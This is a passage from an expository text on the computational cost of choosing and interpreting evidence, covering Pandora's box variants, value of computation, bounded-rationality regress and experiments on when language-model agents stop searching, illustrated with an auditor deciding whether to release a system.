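Some variants have no approximation scheme unless P = NP. In one, the auditor must open certain sources before others, such as an index before the files it lists. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) shows that if these requirements can form any network without loops, it is NP-hard even to guarantee 99.97% of the best value. Plans that fix the order in advance and let the findings determine only when to stop still guarantee a constant fraction of the best value.

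### Why valuing evidence can be harder than understanding it

The release-or-hold example is a *naive Bayes model*: it has a single hidden fact, guilt, and the sources are independent given that fact. Combining the findings from twenty opened sources takes only twenty multiplications, one for each source's likelihood ratio. But to value those sources before opening them, the auditor has to average over more than a million possible combinations of findings.

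Krause and Guestrin prove that computing decision value is #P-complete in naive Bayes models, and that no fast algorithm can approximate it to within any fixed factor unless P = NP.

This is less of a problem for an auditor than it sounds, because an algorithm that is accurate within a factor has to distinguish a value of exactly zero from a tiny positive one, and that difference seldom matters in practice. An auditor can instead simulate the findings many times, work out the best decision in each simulation, and average the expected losses. In the release-or-hold example, the expected loss after any set of findings is between 0 and 23.1, so the average of 10,000 simulations would typically be off by 0.12 or less, however many sources there were.

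Choosing the sources is harder still. In a *polytree*, a network of influences among facts and sources with at most one path between any two of them, working out what a set of findings means is easy. But Krause and Guestrin prove that even in such a network, determining whether any set of sources within the inspection budget reaches a given net value is NP^PP-complete. Finding the best adaptive plan is also NP^PP-hard.

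The problem becomes easy again if the network is a single chain. Suppose a server produces one log an hour, and each hour's state depends directly on only the hours just before and after it. Once the auditor reads the noon log, the morning logs provide no further information about the afternoon. Each log the auditor reads therefore splits the chain into two parts that it can plan separately. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best plan for every short stretch of the chain and combines these into plans for longer stretches. Choosing ten logs out of a hundred takes about 1.7 million evaluations, although there are about 17 trillion possible selections. A similar method finds the best adaptive plan.

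This shortcut fails with even two linked chains, such as the logs of two servers that affect each other. Reading one server's noon log no longer makes its morning and afternoon logs independent, because the morning can still affect the afternoon through the other server. Krause and Guestrin show that choosing the best logs is then NP^PP-complete.

### Choosing noisy tests of a logical formula

An auditor's question often has a logical structure. For example, a system might be safe if its filter or its human review works. Soloviev and Halpern (2020), in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, study an agent that tries to determine whether a logical formula like this one is true. The agent can run k noisy tests, each on one variable, and can test the same variable more than once. It then guesses true, guesses false or declines to guess.

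Suppose the filter and the review each have a 50% chance of working, independently, and each test is right 75% of the time. The auditor can run two tests. It gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 16 for a wrong one, so it should give a verdict only if it is more than 94.1% (16/17) sure.

The best plan is to test one safeguard twice and ignore the other, although both are equally relevant. If the auditor tests the filter twice and both results are positive, the filter works with probability 90%, and at least one of the two safeguards works with probability 95%, which is enough for a verdict. If the auditor instead tests each safeguard once and both results are positive, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%, which is just too low. Economists call ignoring relevant evidence in this way *rational inattention*. Soloviev and Halpern find that for a substantial fraction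 of formulas, the best strategy hardly ever tests some clearly relevant variables.

Working out the best strategy directly means examining a tree of possibilities with 3 × 2ⁿ × (2n)ᵏ endpoints for n variables and k tests. With five variables and ten tests, the tree has 960 billion endpoints. The special case where tests are perfectly accurate and the agent must be certain before it gives a verdict is probably even harder than NP-complete problems. The agent has to find k facts that together determine whether the formula is true, and even checking whether a proposed set of facts does this can be hard.

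One simple rule is to split the tests equally among the variables. This can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy, and in the example it gains nothing. Another is to choose each test at random, which has a positive expected gain whenever any strategy does, because it will sometimes produce the sequence of tests that justifies a guess, and the agent can decline to guess the rest of the time. In the example, random testing gains half as much as the best strategy, but the general result guarantees only that the expected gain is positive.

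Soloviev and Halpern also measure the difficulty of a formula by how many tests an agent needs before it has any chance of making a reasonable guess. By this measure, the hardest formulas are exclusive-ors and their negations, where changing any one variable changes the answer.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If a family of problems is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case quickly as the problems grow, unless P = NP. Any particular audit may still be easy, and an auditor with ten sources can solve the equation for V(h).

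The hard cases may also be unlike real ones. Partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because a well-known method solves it quickly when they are small. The hard boxes that Fu and colleagues build from Partition problems therefore need costs and probabilities with many digits. An auditor that knows its probabilities only roughly has little reason to care about differences in the last digits.

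Real sources also tend to fall into a few types. If an auditor has thirty tests, ten of each of three types, it only needs to know how many of each type raised an alarm. That leaves 11³ = 1,331 cases to consider instead of about a billion.

Simple rules can also come close to the best plan in practice. Krause and Guestrin compared their exact algorithm for chains with the greedy rule, using temperatures from a research laboratory. Both methods chose the most informative hours of the day to take a reading. When the sensor could take readings in fewer than about half of the 24 hours, the best selection reduced uncertainty by several per cent more than the greedy one. With many more readings, the two selections were almost identical.

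A small difference in the score can still matter. In a test on DNA sequences, the expected classification confidence was about the same for the exact algorithm and the greedy rule, but with six observations, the exact algorithm made 25% fewer errors.

### What a fixed plan loses

An auditor can avoid a lot of planning by choosing a batch of sources in advance and opening all of them. The *adaptivity gap* is the value of the best adaptive plan divided by the value of the best fixed batch, and it measures how much value is lost by fixing the batch in advance.

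*Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) shows what determines this gap in Weitzman's problem. Suppose there are 100 identical boxes. Each costs 1 to open and has a 1% chance of containing a prize of 101. An agent that opens them one at a time and stops when it finds a prize gains 0.63 on average. The best fixed batch is a single box, which gains 0.01 on average, so the adaptive plan is worth about 63 times as much. Opening all 100 would lose about 36 on average, because the agent would keep paying after it had found a prize.

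The gap is so large because each box barely repays its cost. Barak and colleagues define a box's *return on investment* as its average prize minus its cost, divided by its cost, where the average counts only prizes at least as large as the reservation value. Here, that return is 1%. The worst possible gap grows in proportion to α, which is 1 divided by the lowest return among the boxes.

The proof constructs a batch from Weitzman's plan. Let R be the average prize under that plan and C the average amount spent opening boxes, so the plan's net value is R − C. The batch includes each box independently with probability β times the chance that Weitzman's plan opens it, where β = 1/(1 + α).

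1. The batch spends βC on average.
2. Its average prize is at least (β − β²/2)R.
3. The definition of α implies that R is at most (1 + α)(R − C).
4. Subtracting the spending from the prize gives a net value of at least (R − C)/(2(1 + α)).

A batch therefore works reasonably well if every source has a high return. In the earlier example of a team looking for one problem to fix, the code review has the lowest return, 2/3, so α is 1.5 and a batch is guaranteed at least 20% of the best value. Commissioning all three investigations at once achieves 95%.

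Weitzman's own plan needs only a little flexibility, because it fixes the order of inspection in advance and lets only the stopping point depend on what the auditor finds. More flexibility helps if there is a deadline and the auditor doesn't know how long each job will take. Barak and colleagues study this case too, with jobs that cost money to start and have value only if they finish in time. For this case, they define α as the highest ratio of any job's cost to its expected net gain when that job has all the available time.

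A fixed list with no option to stop early can be worse than the best adaptive plan by a factor proportional to α. The option to stop reduces this to a factor proportional to √α. If the auditor can also skip any job that needs more time than remains, the plan is worse by at most a constant factor, however large α is. This plan only has to give each job a place in the order and a minimum remaining time, so it fits in a short list, whereas a fully adaptive plan might need an exponentially large tree.

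### Which problems have a reliable rule

Before it looks for the best plan, a bounded auditor can check whether its problem has one of these structures:

| Structure | What a fast method can achieve |
|---|---|
| Independent sources; the auditor keeps the best find and must open a source before choosing it | The best plan, by Weitzman's rule |
| A single chain of records, each linked directly only to its neighbours | The best plan, by working up from short stretches |
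| Independent sources that the auditor can choose unopened | 80% of the best value from n + 1 simple plans, or closer with more computation |
| Equally costly sources whose total value has diminishing returns | About 63% of the best value, by the greedy rule |
| Independent jobs of uncertain length with a deadline | A constant fraction of the best value, from a fixed order with skipping |
| Independent sources with general rules about which must come first | A constant fraction of the best value, but not 99.97% unless P = NP |
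| Sources with general dependence, valued by their effect on a decision | No guaranteed fraction in general |

Many realistic audits belong in the last row. If the auditor can simulate the findings, it can still use different simple rules to draw up several plans, including some that open sources in pairs, and estimate the value of each. It won't know how far the best of these plans is from optimal, but it can avoid relying on a single rule that happens to work badly for its problem.

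## How much thought to spend on choosing what to inspect

An auditor with a hard inspection problem can draw up several plans, simulate them and use the best. But this takes effort that the auditor could have used to read another log. The usual approach is to treat each step of thinking as another kind of inspection, which also takes effort and has an uncertain result.

### Thinking as a kind of inspection

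Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to two 1968 papers, J. E. Matheson's on the economic value of analysis and I. J. Good's on chess programs. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so Good suggested that it examine the lines most likely to improve its choice of move.

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step of thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), Russell and Wefald assume that the agent continues as well as possible after that step, and subtract a penalty for all the thinking involved. On their definition, the agent should stop thinking when no step has a positive value.

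*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987, online 2013) separates the benefits of a computation from its drawbacks. For a medical expert system, the benefit is better information about diseases and treatments. The drawbacks include delay and perhaps a recommendation that the doctor can't understand. The same delay may be harmless when examining a tissue sample but dangerous in intensive care.

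A rough method can therefore be better than a complete analysis. Suppose the complete analysis would reduce the expected loss by 10 but the delay would add 8, while a rough method would reduce the loss by 7 and the delay would add 1. The rough method would reduce the loss by 6 overall, and the complete analysis by 2. Horvitz also favours methods that improve their answer gradually, because an agent can use a partial answer if it has to act early.

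We can add thinking to the earlier equation. Let m stand for the results of the auditor's thinking so far. Then

V(h, m) = min { R(h, m), min over unopened sources s of [ cost(s) + E V(h + finding from s, m) ], min over steps of thinking t of [ cost(t) + E V(h, m + result of t) ] }.

The auditor can now decide, open a source or think further. Thinking further requires it to be uncertain about the results of its own calculations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of someone who can take either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The answer follows from the number itself, so in the ordinary theory they already know it. Lipman lets them regard both answers as possible until they do the calculation.

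In the release-or-hold example, planning can easily take more effort than it saves. Starting with self-report B reduces the expected total by only 0.2 units, from 14.4 to 14.2. If finding this better plan takes more than 0.2 units of effort, the auditor should have opened log A straight away. If a unit is an hour, the auditor has only 12 minutes to think.

The auditor has to estimate the saving because it won't know the exact figure in advance. Suppose planning takes 0.5 units and, judging by similar audits, is equally likely to save nothing, 0.2 or 1. The average saving is 0.4, so the expected total with planning is 14.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 14.5, instead of 14.4 without it. The auditor should skip the planning, even though it would have saved more than it took in one case out of three.

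### How long an optimal agent keeps thinking

Hay and colleagues study an agent that must choose one of several options and can run simulations to estimate how good each one is. Each simulation lowers the agent's utility by c. They prove that, under the best plan, the expected number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

This holds because the best plan is at least as good as choosing immediately, so the expected improvement in the choice must be at least as large as the expected cost of the simulations, and that improvement can't exceed the value of perfect information. The same argument applies to reading records. In the earlier example, each record costs 0.25 and perfect information is worth 20, so the best plan involves reading at most 80 records on average.

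This limit applies only to the average, and a single run can go on much longer. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option works half the time. A new option works either one third or two thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. Let's say choosing an option that works is worth 1 and each simulation of the new option subtracts 0.005 from the total.

Each simulated success doubles the odds that the new option is the better one, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. With this penalty per simulation, the best plan is to stop when the difference reaches two in either direction. Perfect information is worth 0.083, so no worthwhile plan can average more than about 17 simulations, and this one averages 3.6.

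After two simulations, the count is level again with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give this probability as 1/3.) The agent then faces the same problem as at the start, and it can't recover the effort it has already spent, so simulating is still worthwhile if it was before. About once in 660 runs, the count is level after 16 simulations and the agent carries on, even though its next simulation will bring its total effort above the value of perfect information. Successes and failures could alternate forever and the agent would never decide, but this has probability zero.

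In other problems, there is a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. Hay and colleagues prove that if every success rate for the new option is equally likely at the start, the best plan never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility deducted for each one. With c = 0.005, the limit is 47. Each new result can change the agent's estimate less than the previous one could, so eventually the benefit of another simulation can't exceed c.

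### Myopic and blinkered rules

In the example with two possible success rates, the myopic rule stops after one simulation, which has a net value of 0.023, while the best plan is worth 0.032. If the first simulation succeeds, the agent favours the new option, and a second simulation can only strengthen that preference or make the two options equally good. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so the myopic rule assigns the second simulation a value of zero.

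Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule errs only by stopping too early. If doing one more computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, stopping now can't be the best plan. A bounded auditor can therefore trust the rule when it favors continuing, as long as the probabilities it uses are right. When the rule favors stopping, the auditor can trust it only if it would still favor stopping after anything the auditor might go on to find.

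Their *blinkered rule* looks further ahead, but considers only one option at a time. For each option, the agent finds the best plan that simulates only that option, any number of times. It then takes the first step of the best of these plans and repeats the process after seeing the result. In the example, only one option is uncertain, so the blinkered rule finds the best plan overall.

In tests with 25 options, the blinkered rule did much better than the other methods Hay and colleagues tried. Lowering the penalty for each simulation soon stopped helping the myopic rule, because the rule reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. The blinkered rule requires each computation to provide information about only one option. This condition holds for a choice between unrelated suppliers but not for the release-or-hold decision, where every source is relevant to both options.

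An index cannot replace these rules because the agent can choose an option without inspecting it, as with the unevaluated suppliers. The best order of inspection can therefore depend on what other options are available.

Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate using rules designed for gamblers, who lose money whenever they try a bad slot machine. These rules avoid options that look bad, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. They also don't determine when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose its first simulated move by estimated value of information, stop when that value was low, and save unused simulations for later turns. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64% of its games against the standard version.

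### A rule that learns how far to look ahead

Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation by mixing its myopic value with the value of perfect information. The myopic value is often too low because it is calculated as if the agent will stop straight after the computation, while the value of perfect information is usually too high because the agent rarely learns everything.

A mixture works well in the example of the new option. Suppose the agent gives the myopic value a weight of 90% and the value of perfect information a weight of 10%, and continues while the result is above the simulation cost of 0.005:

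| Difference between successes and failures | Myopic value | Value of perfect information | Mixture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.033 | Continue |
| 1 in either direction | 0 | 0.056 | 0.0056 | Continue |
| 2 in either direction | 0 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | Stop |

This is the best plan, although the agent never calculated more than one step ahead. The right weights are hard to find. Callaway and colleagues' program tries different weights on thousands of practice problems and keeps those with the highest average reward after costs. It also includes a third quantity, the value of learning everything about the part of the problem that the computation addresses, and it can increase the weight on cost to allow for later computations.

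In the first test, an agent predicted a yes-or-no outcome after up to 29 steps of deliberation. When the penalty per step was 0.1, the myopic value alone explained the true value of computation. When the penalty was 0.001, the value of perfect information had the larger weight, presumably because the agent could take many more steps. The learned rule always performed within about 5% of the best possible, and on average it did 20% better than the myopic rule.

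Two harder tests involved choosing among two to five options and planning a path through a tree of possible moves. These are the average scores after subtracting the cost of thinking, with the path scores divided by the number of moves:

| Rule | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
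| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think for as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |

The blinkered rule did slightly better than the learned rule at choosing an option, a problem in which each simulation concerned only one option. The learned rule did better than an adapted blinkered rule in the planning problem, where a single computation can affect the value of many paths. On the smaller trees, the learned rule achieved 98.4% of the best possible rule's score.

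None of these scores counts the time spent applying the rule itself. Callaway and colleagues counted it in an imaginary emergency, where an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard counts as a loss of 20. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, so the time spent choosing left room for at most one fewer simulation, and the rule still led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly.

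The comparison leaves out the time spent learning the weights, though the official could do that before the emergency. The method also needs an accurate model of what each computation can reveal. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Deciding how to decide

Solving the equation for V(h, m) is also a computation, and usually a harder one than planning the inspection. The auditor could ask whether solving it is worth the effort, but answering that question would take effort too, as would deciding whether to answer it, and so on without end. In 1967, Leonard Savage asked whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking without running into a paradox.

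In daily life, people eventually stop asking how to decide. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the philosophical task as explaining what makes it rational to stop there. The regress is also a problem for economists, who often assume that agents choose actions imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort. Lipman observes that it seems inconsistent to also assume that these agents choose their methods of thinking perfectly.

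Lipman's reply is to build a complete list of the agent's options:

1. Start with the available actions. The agent is unsure which is best.
2. Add every procedure that it could use to reduce this uncertainty.
3. The agent may not know how well these procedures work or how long they take, so add every procedure for finding that out.
4. Keep going in the same way.

Any finite number of rounds may be too few. A procedure might use a computation from the first round, then one from the second, and so on, so that it belongs to no finite round. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite rounds, using infinite ordinal numbers. He proves that the list is eventually complete, meaning that every way of investigating an option on the list is already on it, as long as there is some limit to how much a single computation can draw on.

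The agent picks whichever option on the complete list seems best to it, without going through these rounds. Lipman argues that we can't sensibly suppose it would do anything else. So it is consistent to model an agent with limited rationality as choosing the procedure it thinks is best.

This shows that a consistent model exists, but it gives an auditor little practical help. Lipman's proof doesn't show how to build the list for a real problem, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given, however wrong they are. An auditor that mistakenly thinks planning is useless will skip it, and under the model it will still be choosing the best option it perceives.

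In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that bounded agents face anything like this infinite problem, because each extra level is much harder to solve than the one before and the benefits soon diminish. In his view, a good solution has to identify which decision problem the agent really faces, show that this problem has a rational action at least in typical cases, and explain why a bounded agent would plausibly face it.

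Thorstad also argues for "level separation", which means judging actions, deliberation and thinking about deliberation separately. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that they realise they might be wrong, so they may be monitoring their own thinking reasonably even though their answer is wrong. Thorstad thinks the common view, that an action is rational whenever a rational way of thinking produced it, is too simple for such cases because it forces us to judge all three levels in the same way. With level separation, we can say that an auditor was right to use the myopic rule even though the rule led it to open the wrong source first.

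In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin considers the regress as part of a broader challenge to the idea that optimising is enough to make a choice rational. Thorstad credits him with a different kind of reply to the regress, which tries to show that from some level up, further deliberation would always lead to the same action. If so, the agent can take that action without deliberating at the higher levels.

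An auditor can also limit the regress by putting an upper limit on what planning is worth, much as it does with perfect information. Thinking about how to plan is useful only if it leads to a better or quicker plan. If a perfect plan found without effort would save 0.4 on average, then planning and thinking about planning are together worth at most 0.4. The auditor still has to estimate that figure, but a rough estimate may be enough to show that it should open a source without planning further.

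### Choosing a rule in advance

The most practical approach is to choose the rule before the audit starts and reuse it. In the release-or-hold example, reading the self-report first saves only 0.2 units of effort per audit. If discovering this takes 5 units, the planning is wasteful for a single audit, but the savings equal the planning effort after 25 similar ones.

Someone still has to decide how long to spend designing the rule, so the regress remains. But the designer can usually take more time than an auditor with a deadline, and can test the rule on past cases where the right answer is now known. The main danger is that the rule will be wrong for new cases. If log A took 11 units to read instead of 10, an auditor using the old rule would still open it after a silent self-report instead of releasing the system, as it should.

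A carefully designed rule may be easy to follow. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that can search for an answer itself or pay a fee to submit a question to a busy human. For a single task, some optimal policy needs only a count of failed searches and two thresholds, one for asking and one for giving up the search while waiting for a reply. In one example, an agent that has already asked should keep searching while the human is unavailable until five searches have failed. If the fee is small, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the fee is very large, it should search for longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search would save the fee.

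### How people and language models search

Real agents don't necessarily follow any of these rules. In 2006, the economists Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson, Guillermo Moloche and Stephen Weinberg reported two experiments on how people gather information before making a choice. Participants paid money for information in one experiment and had limited time in the other. A partly myopic model, in which people choose each step as if they would stop searching afterwards, predicted the overall patterns well. It also fitted the results better than a fully rational model when the two models' predictions clearly differed.

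Researchers have run similar tests on language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model choose actions such as searching or running code. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a version of Pandora's problem. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can check boxes before it guesses, but each check multiplies the final prize by a fraction, such as 0.8. The paper compares the model's behaviour with the rule of guessing if any box's probability of holding the prize is above this fraction, and otherwise checking the most likely box.

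| What the model had | Followed the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning before acting | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

Some of the jump from 23% to 94% is unsurprising, because no agent could follow the rule reliably without knowing the probabilities. But the third row shows that the model also needed to reason about them.

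The rule that Ding and colleagues describe as optimal isn't always optimal with three boxes. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and each check multiplies the prize by 0.55, guessing immediately is worth 0.5, while following the rule, which checks the most likely box first, is worth only 0.44. So the 94% measures how often the model agreed with a sensible rule, which is slightly different from how often it made the best choice.

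The benefits were much smaller in more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, but looking it up reduced the reward for a correct answer. An agent should look up the answer if its chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the reduced reward, is higher than its chance of being right from memory. The model was very overconfident about its memory. Giving it corrected estimates raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. The average was 0.226 for never looking anything up and 0.213 for always doing so.

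The other task was to read data files whose names partly indicated their format. The model could test for the format first or just run its code. Ordinary training by trial and error raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always ran a test first, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high. A model that also received estimated probabilities for each format during training averaged 0.268 and adjusted its behaviour to the penalties.

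Another approach is to make an agent calculate the value of each question before asking it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the myopic rule for this, with a language model estimating all the probabilities. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough, after tuning these alternatives to each task. The myopic rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a game where it had to identify animals and diseases:

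| Cost per question | Myopic rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The best alternative at the highest cost was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities wouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, because under the myopic rule it asks a question only when it expects a net gain. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

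Searching for too long can also make an answer worse. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined a model that searches for documents before answering questions. Over 200 questions, the model made 523 searches, and before 143 of them (27%) it could already have answered correctly. In ten cases, it had the right answer but then searched further and gave a wrong one. Someone who knew the correct answers could have removed a quarter of the searches without reducing accuracy, but a real agent doesn't know them. A fixed limit on searches couldn't do the same, because some questions needed more searches than others.

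An agent can't tell from a relevance score when to stop either. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) shows that if tools have different costs, the agent has to compare each tool's added value with its cost.

Training can teach a model to stop inspecting sooner. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model had to choose one of 14 options, and inspecting them lowered its final score. Both the original model and a trained version found the same leading option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The original model went on to inspect all 14, which took 134 off its score and left it with −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, which took off 27, and finished with 66.29. This is a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often training helps.

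Telling a model when to stop may not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often kept querying a source after judging its results useless. The researchers told several small models that they could answer without evidence, that their steps were limited, what the stopping rule was, or what the cost was. These instructions changed when the models stopped, but didn't make them base the decision on their own judgments of the evidence. When told it could answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B often answered too early. In tests where a source would have started working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. No model did as well by itself as when the surrounding software enforced the stopping rule.

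## When reading and understanding the evidence costs computation

After opening a source, an auditor still has to work out what it means. This can take far more effort than opening it, and two auditors with the same file may learn very different amounts from it.

### Choosing an algorithm instead of an action

In the model by Halpern and Pass, a decision-maker chooses an algorithm, which takes the available information t as its input and returns an action. If s is the state of the world, the expected utility of algorithm M is

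Σ P(s, t) u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over s and t, M(s, t) is the action that the algorithm returns, and C(M, s, t) is its complexity. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or how hard the algorithm is to find. The last two terms depend on s because the decision-maker may not know in advance how long an algorithm will take or what it will return.

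Suppose someone gains $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for getting it wrong, and gains $1 for passing. Without a computer, they should answer if the number is 7 and probably pass if it has forty digits. An agent that could compute without time or effort would never pass.

The *value of computational information* is how much learning some fact q raises the expected utility of the best algorithm:

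E[ max over M of E(u of M | q) ] − max over M of E(u of M).

This is the ordinary value of information with algorithms in place of actions, and the utilities already include the cost of computing.

### Facts that only save work

Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1,000,000 to a decision-maker who learns it. The number is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and the decision-maker has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million out of a trillion. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't make any secret number more likely than another, so the classical calculation gives those digits a value of zero. But they raise the chance of opening the safe from about one in a million, which is worth 95 cents, to certainty, which is worth $1,000,000.

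These digits have steeply increasing returns. Each one halves the number of remaining combinations and so doubles the chance of success. The first digit adds 95 cents to the expected winnings, and the twentieth adds $500,000. An agent following a myopic rule would refuse to pay $1 for the first digit, even though all twenty would be a bargain at $1 each.

The earlier offer of a number in return for factoring a large product is the opposite case. Its classical value is high, but a bounded decision-maker may get nothing from it.

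Many audit documents, such as an index or a guide to a log's abbreviations, are like the half-combination. Suppose a guide contains no evidence about the system's behaviour but would reduce the effort of reading log A from 10 units to 5. Without the guide, the best plan in the release-or-hold example has a total of 14.2. With it, the auditor can skip the self-report and read the log, for a total of 9.4, so the guide is worth 4.8.

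### Why early evidence can dominate

Halpern and Pass also consider the case where absorbing each piece of evidence slightly reduces the decision-maker's payoff. For example, a decision-maker has to guess which of two equally likely states is true, gains 1 if it is right, and can read as many independent signals as it likes. If each signal is right 75% of the time and absorbing it reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best plan is to read until one side leads by three signals and ignore everything after that. The guess is then right 96% of the time, after an average of 5.6 signals.

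Under this plan, the order of the evidence matters. Suppose the first three entries in a file point to guilt and the next ten point to innocence. An auditor that starts at the front stops after three entries and concludes that the system is guilty, while one that starts at the back stops after three and concludes that it is innocent.

Two auditors can also disagree after reading entries in the same order. Suppose one starts out 75% sure of guilt and the other 75% sure of innocence, as if each had already read one entry supporting that view. The first two entries point to guilt and the next four to innocence. The first auditor stops after two entries, convinced of guilt. The second keeps reading and, after six entries, is just as convinced of innocence.

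Psychologists have observed that people often give too much weight to first impressions and sometimes move further apart after hearing the same evidence. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) argues that both can be rational responses to limited resources, though its model doesn't establish that limited resources are why people behave this way. An auditor can reduce the effect of a file's arrangement by reading the entries in random order, which is especially useful if someone may have buried the evidence on purpose.

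### Whether evidence can now hurt

The value of computational information is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. After learning q, the decision-maker can still run the algorithm it would have chosen without it, with the same amount of computation. This requires that the decision-maker can ignore q and find the best algorithm without effort.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) explicitly leaves the effort of working out which machine is best out of players' utilities. Real auditors have to spend that effort. Suppose an auditor receives a free copy of summary C after a silent self-report, when the summary is worth nothing. If the auditor spends 0.5 units working out that the summary is worthless, it ends up 0.5 units worse off than if the summary had never arrived.

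Ignoring evidence may also take computation. The decision-maker may have to choose one algorithm before the information arrives, and that algorithm must handle anything it might receive. More information still can't hurt if one of the available algorithms skips the input without using any computation. But some software loads every attached file before it does anything else, and an auditor may have a legal duty to read whatever the auditee submits. If summary C were the only source and the auditor had to read it, the auditor would use 3 units to read evidence worth 2.4.

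Evidence that takes no effort to obtain or read can also hurt an auditor that misreads it. As we saw, an alarm in summary C after a silent self-report should raise the probability of guilt to only 0.21, so the auditor should still release the system. If the auditor counts the alarm twice, perhaps because two people mention it, its estimate rises to 0.28 and it holds the system. In these cases, releasing would have added 8.4 to its expected loss, while holding adds 9.6, so the summary makes this auditor 1.2 worse off on average.

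### Why a better source can be worse for a limited reader

David Blackwell found a way to rank some sources without knowing which decision they will inform. One source ranks above another if the second can be imitated by adding noise to the first. An agent that updates correctly and reads without effort does at least as well with the higher-ranked source in every decision.

A digest of a log ranks below the log. Suppose a competent colleague reads log A and writes a digest, including each alarm with a probability of 80% and never inventing one. The digest has a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so it is worth 12.5, while the log is worth 15.6 to a competent reader. But as we saw, the log is worth only 6.6 to an auditor who recognises only half of the signs of misconduct. This auditor should prefer the digest, even if both take the same effort to read.

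The ranking also fails for the double-counting auditor, because summary C ranks above having no summary. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) asks which ways of updating respect the ranking. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) applies the answer to rules, such as double counting, that lead to the same belief whether the agent takes in findings one at a time or all at once. For every such rule except Bayes's, the more informative source leads to a worse result on average in at least one decision.

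Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited reader can get out of a source. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. The *usable information* in source X about question Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in V achieves with the source, and H(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary information gain.

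In ordinary information theory, processing a source can't add information about anything else, but it can add usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions contain the same information in the ordinary sense. But a reader with limited computation gets almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information.

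The earlier example of two random bits shows this. Suppose a system is guilty if the bits differ, and the auditor can only use rules that look at one bit. Together the bits contain one bit of information about guilt, but none of it is usable to this auditor until a program reports whether the bits differ, which makes all of it usable.

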